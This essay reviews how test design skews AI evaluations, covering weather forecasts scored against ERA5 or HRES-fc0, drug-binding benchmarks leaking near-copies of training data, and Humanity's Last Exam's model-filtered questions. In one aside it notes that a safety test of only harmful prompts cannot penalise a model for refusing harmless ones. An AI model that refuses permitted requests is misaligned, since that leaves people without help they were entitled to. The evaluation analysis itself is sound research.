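In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found a similar split among other models. They tested four AI ensembles on weather from 2022. Three had trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it. The fourth, WeatherNext 2, had its final training on HRES-fc0 and started its forecasts from that. Scored against ERA5, all four had lower overall temperature errors than the IFS ensemble. Scored against HRES-fc0 two days ahead, the three ERA5 models had errors 43–61% higher than the IFS ensemble's, while WeatherNext 2's was still 31% lower.

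A second test used the same forecasts and events and changed only the reference used to measure the error. On heat and cold records from 2020, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had smaller errors than all three when measured against HRES-fc0. This leaves little doubt that the choice of reference can decide how the forecasts rank on accuracy.

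Studies disagree on which reference contains more heat records. Wessel and colleagues counted more in HRES-fc0 than in ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues, using a coarser grid and thresholds from 1979–2021, counted more in ERA5 (5,129) than in HRES-fc0 (3,514). Which reference has more records may therefore depend on the grid and the baseline years.

### A study in which the reference mattered less

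An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026), compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on extremes of temperature, wind, pressure and rain in 2020. The AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts in most settings. For the models and variables scored against both ERA5 and ECMWF's operational estimates, the results were "broadly consistent".

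Two features of the study probably explain why. First, the researchers scored probabilities derived from the forecasts rather than the raw forecasts. They fitted the best probabilities for each model and grid cell, requiring only that a higher forecast never imply a lower outcome. A model that is always 2 °C too warm relative to the reference isn't penalized, because the fit removes the offset. Second, they changed the AI models along with the reference. When they scored against ECMWF's operational estimates, they used versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from those estimates.

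The June result is therefore compatible with the reversals. It suggests that much of the disagreement between references is steady local offsets, and that the models' underlying information about extremes depends less on which reference is used. However, the researchers fitted the probabilities on the same data they used for scoring, so the scores show what each model could achieve with ideal correction, which people who receive uncorrected forecasts would not get.

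### Which reference is closer to the truth?

Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 more reliable than ERA5 because it uses a newer version of the IFS, more observations and a finer grid. These are good reasons, especially in mountains, but the two winning AI models were also trained on HRES-fc0. To check their result, the researchers used readings from 5,778 weather stations and defined records by each station's own history.

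The AI models also beat the IFS ensemble at the stations. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the IFS's and WeatherGen's was 7% better. At three and a half days, the advantages were 19% and 16%. This supports the ranking under HRES-fc0, although the three-day advantages are less than half as large as on the grid. The AI models also missed far more records than they did on the grid. Between 50% and 52% of station records were above every member of their ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS.

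ECMWF uses the stations' readings to make both ERA5 and HRES-fc0, so the stations are not fully independent of either reference. The AI models were therefore trained on data made partly from these readings, though not on the readings themselves. Thermometers that ECMWF had never used would provide a stricter test.

The researchers also tried to correct the scores for errors in the reference. They treated one dataset as the truth, estimated how often the other would wrongly report or miss an extreme, and adjusted the Brier scores accordingly. After the adjustment, the AI models scored best regardless of which dataset was treated as the truth. This is weaker support than the stations provide, because the method pools error rates across all grid cells even though the two datasets disagree most in particular places, such as mountain ranges. The researchers also warn that the corrected scores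 become unreliable where disagreement is very high.

On balance, the evidence suggests that WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 do forecast record heat better than the 2022 IFS ensemble. But they would look roughly even with it if they were compared using only ERA5.

### Scoring only the records that happened

Another selection effect arises when researchers score only the cases in which an extreme occurred. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose study Van Velthoven and colleagues summarise, compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES on cases that broke earlier local records for heat, cold or wind in ERA5. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew as the margin increased. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI weather models are structurally limited in forecasting conditions beyond those in their training data.

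Three papers from October 2026 dispute that conclusion and object to this kind of scoring. Suppose each day has a 10% chance of reaching 40 °C and otherwise reaches 30 °C, and nobody can predict which days will be hot. One forecaster predicts the average, 31 °C, every day, and another always predicts 40 °C. Over 100 days with ten hot ones, the average squared error is 9 for the first forecaster and 90 for the second. If a tester scores only the ten hot days, the errors are 81 and 0, so the second forecaster looks more accurate.

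Sebastian Lerch and colleagues named this problem the *forecaster's dilemma* in 2017. In terms of the covariance identity, the tester has included exactly the days when the forecaster who always warns does better. False alarms don't lower that forecaster's score because the days when they happen are not in the test. Similarly, a safety test made only of harmful prompts cannot lower a model's score for refusing harmless ones.

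The AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study were at a disadvantage because each gives a single forecast, which its training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which can include an extreme. Wessel and colleagues show that the advantage this gives HRES has little to do with AI, because on observed heat records HRES also had a much lower error than the average of the IFS ensemble, which comes from the same kind of physical model.

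The growing errors at larger margins don't prove a limit on AI forecasts either. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even an ideal forecast of the average can show this pattern. Suppose the best possible forecast is 30 °C and actual temperatures follow a normal distribution around it with a standard deviation of 3 °C. Days above 33 °C average about 34.6 °C, so the forecast seems 4.6 °C too low. Days above 36 °C average about 37.1 °C, so the same forecast seems 7.1 °C too low.

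### What happens when false alarms count

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring rule affects results. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on the same 2022 forecasts, reference and record thresholds. When they scored only observed records, HRES generally had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. With a score that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer ranges.

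Their counts for heat records, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, show why:

| Model | Observed records it missed | Forecast records that didn't happen | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 |

HRES correctly forecast more of the heat records than the AI models did, but nearly two-thirds of the heat records it forecast never happened. It forecast cold and wind records at about the right overall frequency, and its advantage on the observed ones came more from the AI models forecasting far too few. Zhang and colleagues were therefore right that these AI models predict too few records, but their scoring could not show whether HRES's additional correct forecasts came with more false alarms.

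The alternative score is also biased. It gives a penalty of 1 unit when the forecast is 1 °C below the record and the temperature ends up 1 °C above it, but 3 units when the forecast is 1 °C above the record and the temperature ends up 1 °C below it. As Biegert and colleagues concede, this arguably favours AI models trained to minimise squared error, and it makes the score a poor fit for users who are harmed more by a missed heatwave than by a needless warning. When they separated the information in the forecasts from errors in how often or how strongly the models predicted extremes, most of the differences between models came from those errors. All four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less.

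Probability forecasts avoid some of this difficulty. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a record can be right about the odds without choosing between warning and staying silent. The Brier score over all cases penalises both missed records and false alarms, and it gives forecasters no reason to overstate the risk. Wessel and colleagues scored the AI ensembles that beat the IFS ensemble this way.

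A better score over all cases doesn't guarantee better forecasts of record heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored two-day forecasts against ERA5 and found that WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble by 20.8% on a heat-record score that covers all cases. About 99% of the gain came from cases in which no record was broken. On observed records alone, WeatherNext 2's error was 3.1% higher than the ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but judging how well a model forecasts record heatwaves also requires its result on observed records. That result alone is not enough to choose the better model.

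The dispute doesn't settle how AI models perform in weather unlike anything in their training data, because a local record may resemble conditions elsewhere in the world that a model has trained on. In Wessel and colleagues' test, some of the 2022 "records" may not have been new even for their location, because the record thresholds cover years only through 2017, while WeatherNext 2's training data ran through 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues moved the baseline to 2021 and still found an AI advantage for heat when forecasts were scored against ERA5, and the advantage was larger for records broken by wide margins. But only 28 cases in their data exceeded the old heat record by more than two local standard deviations, and some of those may come from the same heatwave in neighbouring cells. For wind, HRES had a lower error on observed records whichever reference was used, so the reference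 alone can't explain that part of Zhang and colleagues' result.

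## Drug-binding predictions tested on near-copies of their training data

Models that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein are tested against laboratory measurements, but about half of the cases in the usual test closely resemble cases in the usual training data. A model can do well on those by memorizing similar cases, and removing the similar cases has changed how some models rank. AI weather models have a related problem, since researchers often score them against the same reconstruction of past weather that they learned from.

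### How researchers train and test binding models

Many drugs are *ligands*, small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. The protein with its ligand attached is a *complex*, and the strength of the attachment is the *binding affinity*. One measure of affinity is the dissociation constant K, the concentration at which the ligand fills half of the protein's binding sites. A lower K means stronger binding. Because K values span many orders of magnitude, most models predict pK = −log₁₀(K). A ligand with a K of 1 nanomolar has a pK of 9, and one that binds a thousand times more weakly has a pK of 6. An error of one pK unit is a tenfold error in affinity.

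Most AI models for this task learn from PDBbind, which pairs structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, with published affinity measurements. Its 2020 version has 19,443 complexes. The usual test, CASF (Comparative Assessment of Scoring Functions), comes from the same collection. Its 2016 version has 285 high-quality complexes, with five ligands for each of 57 proteins. According to *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models*, PDBbind's builders sampled these complexes to reduce repetition. This limits repetition within the test set but doesn't prevent test complexes from closely resembling those in the training data.

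Developers usually guard against data leakage by deleting the CASF complexes from the training data, and *A Geometric Graph-Based Deep Learning Model for Drug-Target Affinity Prediction* (2025) still describes only this step. Deleting them removes only exact copies, the kind of leakage that occurs when a coding model has memorised the fix for a test task. *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* notes that all of the test proteins and a third of the test ligands also occur in the training data, though never paired as they are in the test set.

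The overlap reflects what scientists choose to study. Kinases and proteases, two families of enzymes, are over-represented in PDBbind, according to *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025). The database has only two complexes of APOE4, a protein variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and their ligands are nearly identical. Li, Guan and colleagues point out in *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) that researchers keep developing new drugs for targets that have been popular for years. Elton and Estep explain in *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) that chemists also tend to test dozens or hundreds of variations on one molecular framework. They were describing BindingDB, a larger database of affinities, but the same habit would put series of similar ligands into PDBbind.

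### How CleanSplit finds near-copies

Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, built a filtered version of PDBbind called CleanSplit. They compared every CASF complex with every training complex and calculated four numbers for each pair:

- **Protein similarity:** a program overlays the two protein structures and gives a TM score, which is 1 for identical structures.
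- **Ligand similarity:** the Tanimoto score compares the chemical features of the two ligands and is also 1 when they match completely.
- **Ligand position:** with the proteins overlaid, the RMSD measures how far apart the atoms of the two ligands are, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).
- **Affinity difference:** the gap between the two measured pK values.

They removed a training complex if, compared with any CASF complex, its TM score was above 0.8, its pK was within 1 unit, and

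Tanimoto + (1 − RMSD) > 0.8

The sum lets a close match in one respect make up for a weaker match in the other. Two ligands with a Tanimoto score of 0.6 count as near-copies only if their positions differ by less than 0.8 ångströms, while the limit for identical ligands is 1.2 ångströms. A separate rule removed any training complex if its ligand was nearly identical to a CASF complex's (Tanimoto above 0.9) and its affinity was similar, even if the proteins differed.

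The supplement to *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* lists a CASF test complex, 4F2W, and a training complex, 4WKB, that have the same ligand and nearly identical proteins, with a TM score of 0.99. Their ligands are 0.33 ångströms apart and their pK values differ by 0.27, so the paper's filter removes 4WKB from the training data. The filter also removes 3U92 because it has the same ligand as the CASF complex 1P1N and a matching binding pocket. The proteins in this second pair share only 53% of their sequence, so a filter that compared only protein sequences could have missed the match.

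Graber and colleagues found nearly 600 such pairs, involving 49% of the CASF complexes. To eliminate this overlap, they removed 711 of the 18,623 usable training complexes. They then removed another 1,451 to reduce near-copies within the training data, repeatedly deleting the complex with the most close matches until no close matches remained. This left about 88% of the data.

CleanSplit keeps a training complex that has the same protein as a CASF complex if its ligand is different enough, so it tests models mainly on new protein-ligand pairings, and many of the test proteins also appear in the training data. It also keeps near-copies whose affinity differs by more than one pK unit, because they show how a small change can alter binding. These near-copies could mislead a model that relies on similarity, which would make the test harder than one without them.

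### What filtering did to the models

Graber and colleagues tested how well similarity alone predicts binding affinity by writing a program that averages the affinities of the five training complexes most similar to each test complex. On CASF-2016, its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with the measured values, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. With CleanSplit as the training data, the correlation fell to 0.65.

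The team could retrain only two published AI models, because others lacked public code, training instructions or data. Pafnucy, from 2018, had a root-mean-square error of 1.05 pK units when trained on PDBbind, the lowest in the comparison. When it was trained on CleanSplit, its error rose to 1.48, so a typical error grew from about 11-fold to about 30-fold. GenScore, from 2023, lost much less accuracy, with an error of 1.36 on CleanSplit. The error of GEMS, the team's own new model, rose from 1.22 to 1.31, so Pafnucy fell from first to last of the three.

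There are two reasons for caution about this reversal. First, the developers of GEMS redesigned it after its first version did poorly on CleanSplit, but they ran the other two models with the published instructions or default settings. Second, Pafnucy's original score is hard to reconcile with other work. In *Robustly interrogating machine learning-based scoring functions*, Durant, Boyles and colleagues trained a modified version of Pafnucy on the 2020 PDBbind without removing near-copies, and its correlation on CASF-2016 was 0.74. Graber and colleagues obtained almost the same value, 0.75, after filtering. The size of Pafnucy's drop may therefore depend on how each team trained it.

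The results for GEMS on different parts of CASF-2016 are easier to interpret. Even before filtering, 144 of the 285 test complexes had no near-copy in PDBbind. The errors on the other 141 follow approximately from the published figures:

| Training data for GEMS | Error on all 285 | Error on the 144 without near-copies | Error on the other 141 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDBbind | 1.22 | 1.48 | about 0.88 |
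| CleanSplit | 1.31 | 1.37 | about 1.25 |

The version of GEMS trained on PDBbind scores better on the full test only because it does so well on the complexes with near-copies in its training data. On the rest, the version trained on CleanSplit is more accurate, despite having less training data. The CleanSplit version's errors are also similar on the two groups, so the misleading near-copies that CleanSplit keeps don't seem to have reduced its accuracy much.

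Leakage can also affect which version of a model developers publish. Graber and colleagues trained many versions of GEMS on PDBbind, and some of the best on CASF had only low or moderate scores in cross-validation, which holds back each part of the training data in turn and tests the model on it. The versions with the best CASF scores had little protection against memorisation. The team chose a version by its cross-validation score, but a developer who chose by CASF score would have favoured memorisation.

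The CleanSplit paper doesn't support Elton and Estep's claim that graphDelta, a method from 2020, came second when trained and tested on CleanSplit, while methods from 2023 and 2024 did significantly worse. Graber and colleagues did not retrain graphDelta but took its score from earlier literature, as they did for the other published models apart from Pafnucy and GenScore. Elton and Estep's review also mistakes Pafnucy for the team's own method. Of the three models the team trained on CleanSplit, the oldest had the largest error.

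### LP-PDBBind, the earlier remedy

Li and colleagues first posted their own reorganised dataset, LP-PDBBind ("leak-proof"), in August 2023, more than a year before the first CleanSplit preprint. Other researchers had tried to reduce leakage before LP-PDBBind. They split training and test data by protein family, which usually ignored similarities between ligands, or by date, which left near-identical proteins and ligands in both sets.

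LP-PDBBind re-splits all of PDBbind so that no training protein is more than 50% similar in sequence to any test protein. It allows up to 99% similarity between ligands, because similar ligands may interact differently with different proteins. It is therefore stricter than CleanSplit about protein similarity but more lenient about ligand similarity.

The researchers retrained three AI models and AutoDock Vina, a conventional scoring formula with six adjustable parameters. They also built a new test set, BDB2020+, from 115 complexes with measurements deposited after 2020. The errors below are in kilocalories per mole, where one pK unit is about 1.4:

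| Model | Original version on the LP-PDBBind test set | Original version on BDB2020+ | Retrained version on BDB2020+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDTA | 1.34 | 1.98 | 1.72 |
| IGN | 1.82 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| RF-Score | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| AutoDock Vina | 2.85 | 3.31 | 2.10 |

The original AI models had already trained on some of the proteins and ligands in the LP-PDBBind test set, and possibly on some of the same complexes. The original DeepDTA has by far the lowest error on that test set but comes third on the newer complexes. After retraining on LP-PDBBind, it comes third on the test set too, so leakage probably explains much of its original lead. Leakage seems to have changed the ranking here as well as the scores.

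All four models did better on BDB2020+ after retraining, which Li and colleagues attribute to more diverse training data. However, the model that improved the most was AutoDock Vina, a formula with six parameters and little capacity to memorise. Some of the gain may therefore come from refitting the models to cleaned data.

### Predictions from only half of the complex

A model cannot work out how a ligand fits a protein if it sees only one of them. Durant and colleagues used this fact to measure how much of a CASF score requires any knowledge of binding. They trained one simple model on descriptions of the ligand alone and another on counts of the amino acids around the binding site. A third model received both descriptions, but no information about how the ligand and protein fit together in space. The table gives each model's Pearson correlation with measured affinity:

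| Model | CASF-2016 | Structures from 2019 onwards | Same ligands in different proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ligand only | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Protein only | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Both, without 3D structure | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Five published AI models | 0.74–0.82 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.17–0.35 |

The ligand-only model predicts the same affinity for a ligand whatever protein it binds, yet on CASF-2016 it did slightly better than Pafnucy, the weakest of the five published models. The protein-only model gets some information about the ligand's size, because it counts amino acids within 15 ångströms of the ligand, and a larger ligand has more of them nearby. All the models scored lower on newer structures, but there was still no clear gap between the simple models and the published ones.

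For the last column, the researchers chose 365 complexes in which the same ligands bind different proteins with widely varying strength. Knowing the ligand barely helps predict binding strength in this set, and the published models also did poorly on it.

Durant and colleagues conclude that the published models learned only biases in the dataset. Equal accuracy doesn't prove this, because two models can reach the same score in different ways. But the models clearly relied heavily on the ligand, because when the researchers placed CASF ligands in randomly chosen wrong proteins, the predictions still correlated with the ligands' affinities for their correct proteins.

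Graber and colleagues ran a similar check on GEMS by removing the protein from its input. The ligand-only version had an error of 1.42 when trained on PDBbind and 1.57 when trained on CleanSplit. The full model trained on CleanSplit had an error of 1.31, so GEMS does use the protein. Still, the ligand-only version was close to the full Pafnucy model, which had an error of 1.48. Removing near-copies doesn't remove broader patterns in the data. For example, a map of the data in *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* shows that heavier ligands tend to bind more strongly in much of PDBbind.

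### When resemblance is useful

Durant and colleagues note that learning these patterns can help when people use a model on complexes like those in its training data. For a laboratory making new variants of a well-studied kinase drug, a test full of near-copies may be more representative than CleanSplit.

The value of resemblance to the training data also depends on what the prediction is used for. A ligand-only model may help rank molecules, but it can't predict which of two proteins a molecule will bind more strongly. A model that relies on similar cases will fail where a small chemical change greatly alters the affinity.

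Li and colleagues tested four retrained models on a familiar target and an unfamiliar one. The main protease of the COVID-19 virus has a close relative in the LP-PDBBind training data, while EGFR, a protein involved in several cancers, has none. The models ranked the protease's ligands about equally well, with Spearman correlations between 0.58 and 0.68. For EGFR, the correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.62, and AutoDock Vina fell from first place to last. The tests used only 40 and 23 complexes, so the exact order is uncertain.

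In *HonestAffinity*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the same design choice can improve predictions on familiar cases but worsen them on unfamiliar ones. They trained a model with and without protein features from ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. The features raised the Pearson correlation by 0.034 on CASF-2016 but lowered it by 0.024 to 0.064 on three versions of the LP-PDBBind test set. Li and colleagues defined these versions by data quality, although Wei and colleagues describe them as increasingly strict about similarity. The larger losses therefore don't show that the features do more harm as proteins become less familiar.

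Similar features improved GEMS on CleanSplit, perhaps because CleanSplit leaves many of the test proteins in the training data. To test GEMS and GenScore on new proteins, *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* took seven CASF proteins and removed every complex with a similar binding pocket from the training data. Both models were consistently less accurate on the removed groups than on CASF, even with CleanSplit's filtering. CASF scores can therefore overstate accuracy on new proteins even after near-copies are removed from the training data. *PLANET v2.0* (2026) also reports a decline on complexes added in the 2024 version of PDBbind. Their ligands resembled earlier ones but their proteins were more varied, which suggests that unfamiliar proteins caused the drop.

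*Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* cites two earlier studies in which models that predict where a ligand sits in a protein, including DiffDock, also did worse when the test excluded cases similar to their training data. The evidence is less direct for newer predictors like AlphaFold 3, which predict the protein's structure and the ligand's position together. Elton and Estep tested one of them, Boltz-2, on antiviral compounds. It was among the most accurate AI tools overall, but results varied notably between viral proteins, for reasons that may be unrelated to how closely the test cases resembled its training data. Hsu, Grevtsev and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Predicted Complexes Teach Machine Learning to Compute Drug Binding Affinity?*, found that the benefit of adding predicted structures to an affinity model's training data depended critically on the quality of those structures. If these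 predictors are less accurate on unfamiliar complexes, their structures will be least useful for the proteins on which affinity models most need more data.

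## Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were kept because models failed them

About half of the usual drug-binding test is easier than it should be because it resembles the models' training data. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, was meant to have no easy questions. It includes only questions that several leading language models had already failed. This selection puts those models at a disadvantage against others, and it lets in questions that they "failed" only because the recorded answer was wrong.

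### How the builders assembled the exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, released the exam in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted.

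Every question had to have a short answer that a computer could check. About three-quarters require an exact answer, such as a number, and the rest are multiple-choice. For example, one asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

Before contributors could submit a question, the organisers' software tested it on the filter models. Questions with images went to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text-only questions, which make up about 86% of the exam, went to those four and to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. Every filter model had to get an exact-answer question wrong. One filter model could get a multiple-choice question right, since its answer might have been a guess. (Elsewhere in the paper, the rule for multiple-choice questions is that the models must do worse on average than random guessing.) If a model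 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer choices.

The software logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. The *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that expert review cut these to about 6,000 candidates. The organisers chose the 2,500 public questions from these candidates, along with a hidden test set for checking whether developers have tuned their models to the public questions.

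The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose questions in their own fields to review. In the first round, one to three of them scored each question and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and the most careful reviewers picked the best questions. The instructions gave an estimate of three to five minutes per question, and reviewers didn't have to verify an answer if that would take longer than five. A hard question could therefore enter the exam even if only its author had solved it.

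### Why the filter models start behind

Suppose a builder keeps only the questions that model A gets wrong. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of all candidate questions that models A and B answer correctly, and p_AB the share that both answer correctly. B's score on the finished test is then

P(B right | A wrong) = (p_B − p_AB)/(1 − p_A)

Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of the candidate questions correctly, including 50% that both get right. If the filter keeps only the questions A failed, A scores zero and B scores (0.60 − 0.50)/0.40 = 25%, even though they were equally accurate on the full set of candidates.

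B's score depends on how far its successes overlap with A's. If the two models' errors were independent, both would be right on 36% of the candidates and B would still score 60%. A close relative of A would do much worse. Suppose a newer version of A is right on 65% of the candidates, and both versions are right on 59%. The newer version scores only 15% on the filtered test and ranks below B, although it scores higher than B on the full pool.

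Real filter models score above zero because they don't always give the same answer twice. If a model solves a particular question 30% of the time, the question has a 70% chance of passing that model's filter, and the model then has a 30% chance of solving it in the exam. Phan and colleagues left such questions in. They published these scores for the text-only questions at launch:

| Model | Filter model? | Score |
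|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |

DeepSeek-R1's lead over o1 is smaller than the margin of error, which is about one point for each model. Even a larger lead would have been weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1 was better, because o1 had already failed almost all of these questions and DeepSeek-R1 had not been used to filter them. The table doesn't prove that the filter changed the order, though. Grok 2 wasn't used to filter the questions either, and it came second to last.

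The exam's mix of subjects also affects how models compare, as it did in the BenchHub experiment. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and o3-mini answered 18.6% of the text-only mathematics questions correctly but only 5.2% of those in the humanities and social sciences. If the eight subject groups counted equally, o3-mini's lead over DeepSeek-R1 would shrink from 4.9 points to about 1.5.

### An experiment with 18 filter models

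The launch scores can't show how the same models would have ranked under another filter. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on older language models. They filtered four existing datasets 18 times each, with a different filter model each time. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

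The researchers used a filtering method called AFLite. They first gave the filter model some training on the task and used it to turn each item into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the training data, and deleted the test items that most of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until few such items were left, then trained all 18 models separately on the full task and scored them on the remaining items.

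Stronger filter models produced tests that were harder for all the models tested. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered by the strongest model, where guessing would score about 33%.

The filter hurt some models more than others. When the filter model and the tested model started from the same pretrained model, the tested model nearly always fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Phang and colleagues had trained the two copies separately, so the disadvantage came from the pretrained model they shared.

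Rankings also differed between filter models even when the researchers ignored these related pairs. Some of this is noise, because scores on the filtered MNLI and SNLI tests were bunched just above chance, where a few lucky answers can move a model several places. On the everyday questions, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher. The fall of the related models is better evidence of bias, since random variation would have moved some of them up.

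Phang and colleagues also looked at datasets whose items people had written to fool a particular model, which makes them more similar to Humanity's Last Exam. On two rounds of one such dataset, ANLI, the targeted model scored markedly below chance, while most other models scored about at chance. But the comparison covered only two targeted models, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion from it.

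The experiment doesn't show whether the handicap extends to later models of the same family. It compared copies of one pretrained model, whereas a company's next model usually comes from a new round of training on different data. Later results on Humanity's Last Exam show no large effect. OpenAI supplied four of the six filter models, yet its o3-mini led at launch, and its GPT-5 later scored 25.3%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 21.6%. A small handicap could still have narrowed these leads. Testing for one would require running newer models on the questions the filter rejected and checking whether relatives of the filter models do better there. The same question applies to safety datasets whose builders kept the prompts on which particular models misbehaved.

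The exam's builders used several filter models, which spreads the handicap among them but still puts them all at a disadvantage to models that weren't used as filters. Phang and colleagues suggest a similar mixture, but warn that filtering would still select items whose answers people dispute.

### Why wrong answers pass the filter

If a question's reference answer is incorrect, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The question then looks hard and passes the filter.

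Let e be the share of submitted questions with a wrong reference answer, and s the share of sound questions that the filter models solve. If every question with a wrong answer passes, the share of wrong answers among the survivors is

e/(e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

Suppose that 5 out of 100 submissions have a wrong answer and the models solve 80% of the other 95. The survivors are 5 faulty questions and 19 sound ones, so about 21% of the finished test is wrong. If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, more than half of it is wrong. Better filter models therefore leave a larger share of errors for the reviewers to catch. (In practice some faulty questions fail the filter, because a model makes the same mistake as the author.)

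About 19% of the attempts to submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam passed the filter. If each attempt had been a separate question, and every question submitted with a wrong answer had passed, a 3% error rate among the submissions would have become 16% among the questions that reached the reviewers.

Several groups have since checked the exam. Phan and colleagues had experts examine a sample of 200 questions, let the question writers reply, and removed or revised questions with problems like those the experts found. In a second sample of 200, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions against published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's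 Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

The builders then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. They attribute much of the difference to procedure. When they counted a question as faulty if even one expert objected, their figure rose to 25%. In several cases, one reviewer settled the matter with an old paper or basic concept that the others had missed. They also point out that some answers rest on the contributors' own experiments, which reviewers can't look up. That is a fair objection to calling those answers wrong, but answers that outside experts can't confirm are a weak basis for scoring models.

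In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 text-only physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning. They found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Given the sample size, the true rate for such questions could plausibly be from 10% to 25%. The team also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

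*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest check. A team from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, sorted all 2,500 questions with help from outside experts and repeated attempts by AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, so the 1,143 figure overstates the problem. The published scores allow a better estimate. For most models, revising the questions with a faulty statement or answer raised the overall score by about 26% as much as the score on those questions alone, so these questions must make up roughly a quarter of the text-only exam.

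| Check | Questions | Share with a fault | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | 15.4% | Experts disagreed with the answer |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry, health | About 18% | Experts disagreed with the answer |
| FutureHouse | Biology, chemistry | About 29% | Answer incorrect or misleading |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Selected physics questions | 16% | Answer incorrect or unphysical |
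| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only exam | About 26% (calculated) | Question or answer needed revision |

The figures measure different things. Many of the computer science revisions, for example, fixed notation that had garbled the question. But even by the lowest figure, about one answer in seven is in dispute.

These checks don't prove that the filter caused the errors, because nobody has published an error rate for the questions that models solved. The five-minute limit on verification would have let errors through even without a filter. Phang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on the cause, since they filtered MNLI and SNLI, where five people had labelled each item and a majority had agreed on the answer. The items removed first had high agreement, while agreement on the surviving items fell as the filter models got stronger. Their filter was clearly more likely to keep disputed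 items, though disputed items are not always mislabelled.

Human answers can help separate hard questions from flawed ones. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. They model the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = σ(γ(β − θ))

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The last term, γ, describes how strongly the question rewards skill. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard, but people who know more history are more likely to get it right, so γ is high. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state, so skill helps little and γ is close to zero. A builder who knows only that all the filter models failed can't tell these two kinds of question apart.

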